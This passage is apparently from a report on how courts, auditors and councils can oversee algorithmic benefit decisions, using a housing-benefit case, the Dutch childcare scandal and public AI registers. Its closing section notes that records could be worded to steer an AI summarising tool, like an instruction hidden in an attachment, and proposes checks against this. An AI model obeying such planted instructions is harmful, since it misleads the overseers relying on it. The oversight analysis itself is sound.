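| Expert appointed by the court | How the system works and whether it produced this result | Fees and delay, and the case may depend on one person's opinion |
| Running the system on test cases | Which changes in the input alter the result, without revealing the model | The expert may miss rare effects, and learns nothing about what officials did |

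Having only the judge inspect the evidence can work for a short document, such as a contract clause that a supplier wants to keep secret. It works poorly for a model, because finding a fault usually takes someone with a reason to look for one. Caputo prefers protective orders for suppliers' secrets and argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not be used to make decisions about people's rights.

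Testing takes little work if the expert knows what to test. In Ms A's case, changing one income figure is enough. But suppose the model contains an unfair rule that affects one application in 1,000. If the expert runs 500 random applications, there is about a 61 per cent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that none of them will be affected. An expert who can read the model may find the rule in an afternoon. A court that suspects a hidden fault should therefore combine inspection with tests.

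Whether the evidence gets tested can depend on cost. If an expert needs 20 hours at €150 an hour, the bill is €3,000, more than four times Ms A's monthly rent. She is unlikely to risk that sum over one delayed payment. The court could appoint an expert to examine each model version once and use the report in every case about that version. With 30 cases, the cost would fall to €100 each, and the expert would only have to answer new questions. Applicants in later cases must still be able to challenge the report, or a mistake in it would harm all of them.

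### Deference to audit

Caputo's proposal takes this sharing of work further. Because American judges can't easily tell whether a complex model is sound, they would check how thoroughly the agency has had it examined. The court would presume that the technical parts of the agency's decision were reasonable if the agency had compiled its system dossier, tested and monitored the model, and had an independent body verify that it met set audit standards. Otherwise, the court would be more sceptical.

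Caputo rejects the more familiar solution of making agencies explain each AI-assisted decision in terms a judge can follow. An agency could invent a convincing explanation afterwards, which wouldn't show the court how the decision was made. An audit can also cover many decisions at once, so the cost of oversight need not rise with every new case.

Despite the presumption, a challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed, and could use the dossier to find it. Merely asserting that AI is untrustworthy would not be enough. Caputo suggests that the Government Accountability Office, inspectors general and audit units inside agencies share the auditing, with a central body auditing the systems that have the greatest effects. The outside auditors would need more technical staff.

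Auditors would check whether the decisions are right, and the court would then review their audit. This answers the objection that judges would check paperwork while nobody examined the substance. Caputo concedes that the proposals are mostly procedural and calls this "an odd turn" in an article that criticises excessive procedure. Caputo hopes that better methods for understanding models will one day let courts review substance more directly, but presents this as speculation.

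The strength of that answer depends on what the auditors do. An auditor who only confirms that the city tested its model for bias has checked the procedure but not the result. To check the result, the auditor has to repeat the test on the city's data. Courts could defer only to findings that an independent auditor has reproduced. The SyRI court had good reason not to rely on the inspectorate's validation, since the court could not see the work and the inspectorate was not independent of the system. Caputo's standard would probably exclude that validation too. But Caputo would allow the legislature to delegate the audit standards to the executive, which would then help set the test that its own agencies have to pass.

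An audit of the model also can't settle Ms A's case. The auditors could correctly report that seven in ten held applications contain an error even if the register lists the wrong income for her. The judge should therefore defer only on the technical questions the auditors examined. The judge should decide without any presumption whether the facts about Ms A were true, whether the official checked them and whether the law allowed the hold.

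If the court finds a fault in the system, it also has to decide what happens to everyone else the system affected. Caputo warns that cancelling every decision made with a faulty system could leave many people waiting while the agency decides their cases again. Cancelling all 1,500 holds would help the 450 applicants who made no mistake, but would also release 1,050 payments on applications with errors. The court could instead give the city two weeks to re-examine every hold in which the two income figures differ, and order it to pay anyone whose case it has not finished by then.

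### The file for Ms A's case

The city should be able to assemble most of Ms A's court file from records it already holds. The table lists what it would submit.

| Document | What the judge can establish |
|---|---|
| A two-page summary with references to the other documents | What happened, in order, and where to find the proof |
| The letter of 10 March 2026 and the legal provision it cites | What the city decided and what power it relied on |
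| Ms A's application, the register extract and the employer's report | That she declared €1,510, that the register listed €1,150, and that the employer had reported €1,510 |
| The log entry for case HB-07312, with the hash held by the audit office | What the system recorded, and that nobody has changed the entry since the hash was deposited |
| A report on rerunning model version 3.2 | That the recorded figures give 0.64 and the correct ones 0.31 |
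| Settings file 14 and the minutes of its approval | Who chose the threshold of 0.60, and for what reasons |
| The instructions to staff and the record of the official's actions | That the official should have compared the two incomes but confirmed the hold after 40 seconds |
| The model's test results and any audit report | How often it is wrong, overall and for different groups |
| A list of known faults and similar complaints | Whether the city already knew about swapped digits in the register |
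| A list of everything withheld, with reasons | Whether to order disclosure, and in which form |

The city should include the list of known faults even if nobody asks for it, because applicants can't request a list they don't know exists. It should also name an employee who understands the model and can answer questions in court. The employee who wrote the rerun report would be a good choice, since Ms A's lawyer could ask for another test during the hearing.

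Ms A should receive the same file as the judge, apart from any material the court agrees to protect. Other applicants' names must be removed from the complaints, and the supplier may ask that only an expert see the model's weights. Neither restriction affects the main evidence, because her case depends on two income figures and one rerun.

Once the city's lawyers had read this file, they would probably advise the city to pay her before the hearing.

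## Reporting to legislatures, audit offices and the public

If the city pays Ms A before the hearing, the court never rules on the system. The threshold stays at 0.60, and next year the model will flag other people whose applications are correct. Even a judgment in her favour would only settle whether the city broke the law in her case. The choices behind the system may all be lawful, but the elected council might still reject some if it knew about them.

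### Choices that individual cases cannot settle

If the city estimated from a random check that 1,975 of the 20,000 applications contained an error, it could show the council what effect different thresholds would have.

| Threshold | Payments held | Errors caught | Wrongly held | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2,200 | 1,435 | 765 | 540 |
| 0.60 | 1,500 | 1,050 | 450 | 925 |
| 0.70 | 900 | 660 | 240 | 1,315 |

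Raising the threshold to 0.70 would spare 210 people a wrongful hold but let another 390 errors through, and a court could not decide for the council whether to make that change.

The model's target is also a policy choice. The city trained its model to predict errors of any kind. If the register had been right about Ms A's income, the city would have owed her more money, so a model trained to predict only overpayments would probably not have flagged her. A council might still want to find people who receive too little, but it is unlikely to want to stop their payments.

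Appeals rarely bring such questions to the council, because each applicant argues only about their own case. Successful appeals can even reassure councillors that the system corrects itself.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud. It paid the benefit in advance and checked the costs afterwards. If parents could not document a small part of the costs, it often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

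From 2013, a self-learning model scored applications for risk, partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. But much of the harm began outside the model. In the best-known case, a fraud team suspected a childminding agency in 2014, and the authority stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used the agency, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong.

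The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of these families in 2017. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, then kept asking what had happened to the families and how many others there were, but the answers were often late or incomplete. A legal adviser at the authority had written in a March 2017 memo that it had wronged the families and should compensate them, but parliament did not receive the memo until October 2020. Ministers also withheld internal documents on the ground that they contained officials' personal views on policy.

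The facts came out through the parents' lawyer, the two members of parliament, and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in November 2020. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, also blamed parliament for passing a law that left little room for individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for upholding the harsh practice for years. The government resigned in January 2021.

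Since July 2021, ministries sending documents to parliament have also published the internal notes on which ministers based their decisions. The government also introduced the Algorithm Register after the scandal, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Repairing the damage has been slower. NL Times' *Dutch gov't overambitious; Budgets for social probelms often unused* (2024) reports the Netherlands Court of Audit's finding that the tax authority, which has to compensate the victims, lacks the staff and up-to-date computer systems to do so.

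An honestly completed register entry might have revealed the nationality indicator years earlier, but it would not have revealed the memo. Besides a description of the model, Parliament needed yearly figures on how many benefits the authority had stopped and reclaimed, and access to the warnings written by the authority's own officials.

### What public registers contain

Four public registers show how governments now describe their systems to outsiders.

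| Register | Who publishes | What an entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Government bodies, so far mostly municipalities | Purpose, risk category (high-risk, impactful or other) and any impact assessment |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central departments, and other central bodies that deal with the public | Purpose, responsible team, role in the decision, data and risks |
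| AI Act database | Providers of Annex III systems, and public bodies that use them | From providers, the purpose and a brief description of the data and logic; from public bodies, summaries of their impact assessments |
| US federal inventory | Federal agencies, except defence and intelligence | Purpose, stage of use and, for high-impact uses, testing, monitoring and appeals |

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) found that 70 central government organisations had published only 5 per cent of their 433 AI systems, or about 22, in the Dutch register. Not every system has to be registered, and about two-thirds of the 433 had no direct effect on citizens or businesses. But even if all 22 were among the remaining 144 or so, the register would have covered only about 15 per cent of the systems that directly affected citizens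 or businesses.

The Court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, gave a likely reason for gaps in oversight. Organisations assess their own systems and have an incentive to classify them as minimal risk so that fewer requirements apply.

The number of records under **the UK standard** is growing quickly. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, including 53 that the government had added in the previous 12 months. *Designing transparency for government AI* put the total at 125 in spring 2026, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an independent collection, lists 136 records from 73 bodies. Departments published records for every in-scope tool they had identified by March 2025.

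Outsiders cannot check whether departments have identified all the relevant tools. In *Government Departments*, a written answer to parliament, the minister Murray (2026) acknowledged that nobody centrally counts every tool in use. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is government policy, not law, but a team seeking money for a tool within the standard's scope must first commit to publishing a record. This gives officials a strong reason to register new projects and a weaker one to register tools they have already paid for. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows exemptions, such as when publication would help people game a process.

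**The AI Act database** was not yet operating in the summer of 2026. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that the European Commission would not establish it until the second half of 2027. The European Commission's *Deployments*, part of a trial version, listed 22 entries in August 2026, but they appear to be test data. For example, a "Demo Deployer" had registered a product called "VisionAI 3000".

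It is unclear when the duty to register begins. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Article 49, which contains the duty, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which Annex III systems are high-risk apply only from December 2027, so the uncertainty is the same as for the right to an explanation in Article 86. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, treats December 2027 as the deadline for most Annex III systems, while Henning notes that companies might already have to register.

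Once the database is running, anyone will be able to read and search most of it, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section, so the public will learn less about some of the most intrusive uses.

A provider may also decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people, as the city's model does. The Commission proposed ending the duty to register systems exempted this way, but Parliament and the Council restored it, as the legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The final text in the Official Journal of the European Union, however, removes two fields from the register entries, including the summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk. Authorities can still request the full assessment.

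**The US inventory** is the largest of the four. Its 3,611 uses include many projects not yet in operation, and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* counts 1,818 that agencies have deployed or piloted. The total is also a poor guide to growth. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 in a year, mainly because the agency began to list research projects it had left out before, its spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

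The inventory is weakest on the uses that overseers most need to examine. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information on managing risks. The Justice Department says its list is incomplete because it has withheld some information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

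Agencies can also avoid the high-impact label. A use gets the label only if AI is the "principal basis" for a decision. Agencies listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. Under this test, the city could argue that its official's confirmation, not the score, was the principal basis for holding Ms A's payment. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the previous administration's policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

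### Whether anyone uses registers, and whether they change systems

Researchers and journalists use these registers and sometimes find things the agencies did not point out. Brookings matched entries for more than 1,000 American uses across two years and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the riskier category, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Matching the entries was harder than it should have been because some agencies did not give them permanent identification numbers.

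There is much less evidence that the people affected by decisions read registers. Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes many as hard to find or uninformative. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* lists a March 2026 evaluation of how British records affect public understanding and trust, but gives no results.

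Publishing their inventories has changed what agencies report in them. American agencies had until April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to certain high-impact uses of AI or stop those uses. Around the deadline, several edited their inventories; some added details, and some removed the high-impact label. Removing the label may correct a mistake or let an agency avoid the safeguards, and readers cannot tell which from the inventory alone.

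*Designing transparency for government AI* argues that earlier disclosure could have reduced the harm in cases such as Robodebt. This is plausible only if someone outside government reads the register entry and can make officials respond. The city could make this more likely by printing the entry's address on every letter about a held payment. Each entry should carry a permanent number and the date of its last check. If nobody has confirmed an entry for a year, the register should mark it as out of date. Such a mark would have warned readers that Amsterdam's claims for Smart Check were old.

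### How an audit office examines a system

An audit office can examine more than what an agency chooses to publish. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024) describes two kinds of audit that the court's special powers support. Regularity audits examine the government's annual reports, and performance audits examine whether policies have the intended effects and whether the government works efficiently.

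The Court developed a method for algorithms in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* and tried it on three systems. Auditors look at each system from five perspectives:

- **Governance and accountability:** who is responsible, and what the system is supposed to achieve
- **Model and data:** whether the data suit the purpose, and whether anyone tests the results for errors and bias
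- **Privacy:** whether the organisation uses personal data lawfully
- **IT general controls:** who can open or change the system, how the organisation manages changes, and whether it keeps backups
- **Ethics:** whether the system respects people's autonomy and treats them fairly, a question that also runs through the other four

For each risk, the auditors ask what the organisation does about it and look for evidence. If the city said that only two people could change the threshold, an auditor would ask for the list of user accounts and compare it with the staff register.

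In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit applied the method to nine algorithms that government bodies were using. Its *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three passed, including an automated system that decides whether people are medically fit to drive. The other six exposed the government to risks ranging from bias to data leaks.

The most common problem was basic security. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Three had inadequate IT general controls: the agency that paid businesses for fixed costs during the pandemic, the office that assesses state pension applications, and the benefits department that awards housing benefit. In organisations like these, someone could change a threshold or an income figure and nobody would be able to establish who did it.

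Other failures concerned the models themselves. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicted where crime was likely. The office responsible for identity documents had outsourced an algorithm that judges the quality of passport photographs. It could not tell for itself whether the algorithm worked properly, so it might not notice if the algorithm rejected photographs of people with darker skin more often.

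The audit shows that outside examiners can find serious weaknesses without inspecting a model's internal workings. It covered only nine algorithms, chosen by auditors, so it cannot show how common these weaknesses are across government. Good controls do not make a policy right, so the city's audit office should examine results as well as controls. It could repeat part of the city's random checks and run the reconstruction test on the decision log.

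### What reporting duties, votes and expiry dates add

A legal duty to report gives the council information every year, whether or not there has been a scandal, but it does not guarantee that the information is useful. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Serious problems implementing government policy at 3 ministries* (2025) found that ministers had told parliament about few results of their policies in 2024, and that members could not tell whether government policy had caused the results ministers did report.

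In its 2024 investigation, the Court found the same problem with AI systems. For 35 per cent of the systems they were using, organisations did not know whether the system met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set goals beforehand. The council should therefore set a goal when it first approves the system, such as catching at least half of all errors while wrongly holding no more than 300 payments. At a threshold of 0.60, the city would catch 1,050 of 1,975 errors, which meets the first part of that goal, but it would wrongly hold more than 300 payments.

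A vote on material changes would stop officials from replacing an approved system with a different one under the same name. Caputo's trigger requires an agency to follow a new procedure after such a change, but the agency still makes the decision. The council could require its own vote on a new threshold, a new target, or a new version that changes more than, say, 10 per cent of the holds. In the earlier version comparison, 400 of 1,500 holds differed, or 27 per cent, so the new version would need a vote.

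Councillors cannot approve every repair. If officials discover that the register has swapped digits, they should release the affected payments at once and report this afterwards. The council could allow any urgent change that only releases money, and require a vote within two months if officials want to keep the change.

If a system's approval expires after three years, its supporters need a majority to keep it, whereas without an expiry date it continues until a majority votes to end it. The supporters will need figures to win that vote. Councillors may still renew the system without reading them, especially if the city has dismissed the staff who used to do the work by hand. The city should keep a tested procedure for working without the system, so that councillors can reject a bad one without leaving thousands of applications unprocessed.

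Oakland, California, already does something similar for surveillance technology. Since 2018, city departments have needed the council's approval before using it and have had to report on it each year.

### The city's annual report to its council

The following report, with invented figures, would fit on one page.

**Housing-benefit scoring system: report to the council for 2026**

| Subject | Result |
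|---|---|
| Applications scored | 20,000 |
| Payments held | 1,500, at a threshold of 0.60 |
| Wrongly held | About 450, probably between 360 and 540. We reversed 45 holds on appeal. We also re-examined 200 of the other 1,455 and found 56 to be wrong. |
| Errors missed | About 925, probably between 630 and 1,350. We checked 500 of the applications that the model did not flag and found 25 errors. |
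| Appeals | 45, all successful. About 405 other people whose payments we wrongly held did not appeal. |
| People who changed jobs during the year | 4,000 applications, about 180 wrong holds (4.5 per cent) and 9 appeals |
| Everyone else | 16,000 applications, about 270 wrong holds (1.7 per cent) and 36 appeals |
| Known fault | Swapped digits in the income register. We now search for them before we hold a payment. |
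| Changes to the model | None this year. Version 3.3 is ready. It would hold 400 payments that version 3.2 released, and release 400 that version 3.2 held. |
| Decisions for the council | Whether to raise the threshold to 0.70, whether to approve version 3.3, and whether to stop using the model for people who have recently changed jobs |
| Responsible official | [Name]. The audit office has checked the figures. |

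Had the city left out the random checks, it could truthfully have reported that 97 per cent of its holds had stood.

Of the 56 wrong holds in the re-check, 24 affected people who had changed jobs, although job changers submitted only a fifth of the applications. The figures come from small samples, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Job changers also appealed less often. A councillor could ask whether employers report new salaries late, and whether the city should phone these applicants before stopping their money. The city would also have to find and pay the people who did not appeal, and it can do that only by re-examining the remaining holds.

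The report should give the previous years' figures in the same form, so that officials cannot switch to more flattering measures. The city should check that no group in the report is so small that readers could identify someone, then publish the report and link it to the register entry.

### AI tools for overseers

Even a one-page report draws on thousands of records that councillors have no time to read. Caputo sees this as an old problem in American government, the "capability-accountability trap". Agencies become more expert to deal with complex matters, which makes their work harder for courts, Congress and the public to understand. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," during deliberations on a technical dispute about emissions.

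In Caputo's view, adding procedure makes this worse, as the air-quality standard showed, but AI could help because it reduces the effort needed to understand an agency's record. It could translate technical material, identify the assumptions behind a conclusion, and let overseers query a large record directly. They could then test the agency's reasoning instead of just checking that the paperwork exists.

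Caputo distinguishes understanding why an agency made a decision from knowing who is responsible for it. A language model could help a councillor with both by reading all 1,500 log entries for held payments, grouping them by cause, and listing who approved each change to the settings. A person who spent ten minutes on each entry would need 250 hours. Caputo thinks current technology is good enough for the basic design if developers test it for each field and legal safeguards accompany it.

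But a councillor who relies on such a tool may come to depend on it instead of on the city's officials, and it may be just as hard to check. The tool might produce a clear summary that attributes most wrong holds to missing documents but omits the swapped digits, and the councillor would have no reason to doubt it. If the council used the same model as the city, both might miss the same fault. An official or supplier could also word the records to steer the summary, much as a dishonest applicant could hide an instruction in an attachment.

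The council can guard against some of this. The tool should link every claim to the log entries behind it. Staff should also read 100 of the 1,500 entries themselves, chosen at random. If the tool missed a fault that affected 60 entries, the sample would have about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For a fault that affected only five, the chance would be about 29 per cent. The council could also plant known faults in a copy of the records and see whether the tool finds them. Caputo's dossier is meant for the agencies' systems, but overseers should also keep one for their own tools.

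No tool can find what officials have left out of the record. Even if Dutch members of parliament had searched every document the ministry sent them before October 2020, they would not have found the adviser's memo.
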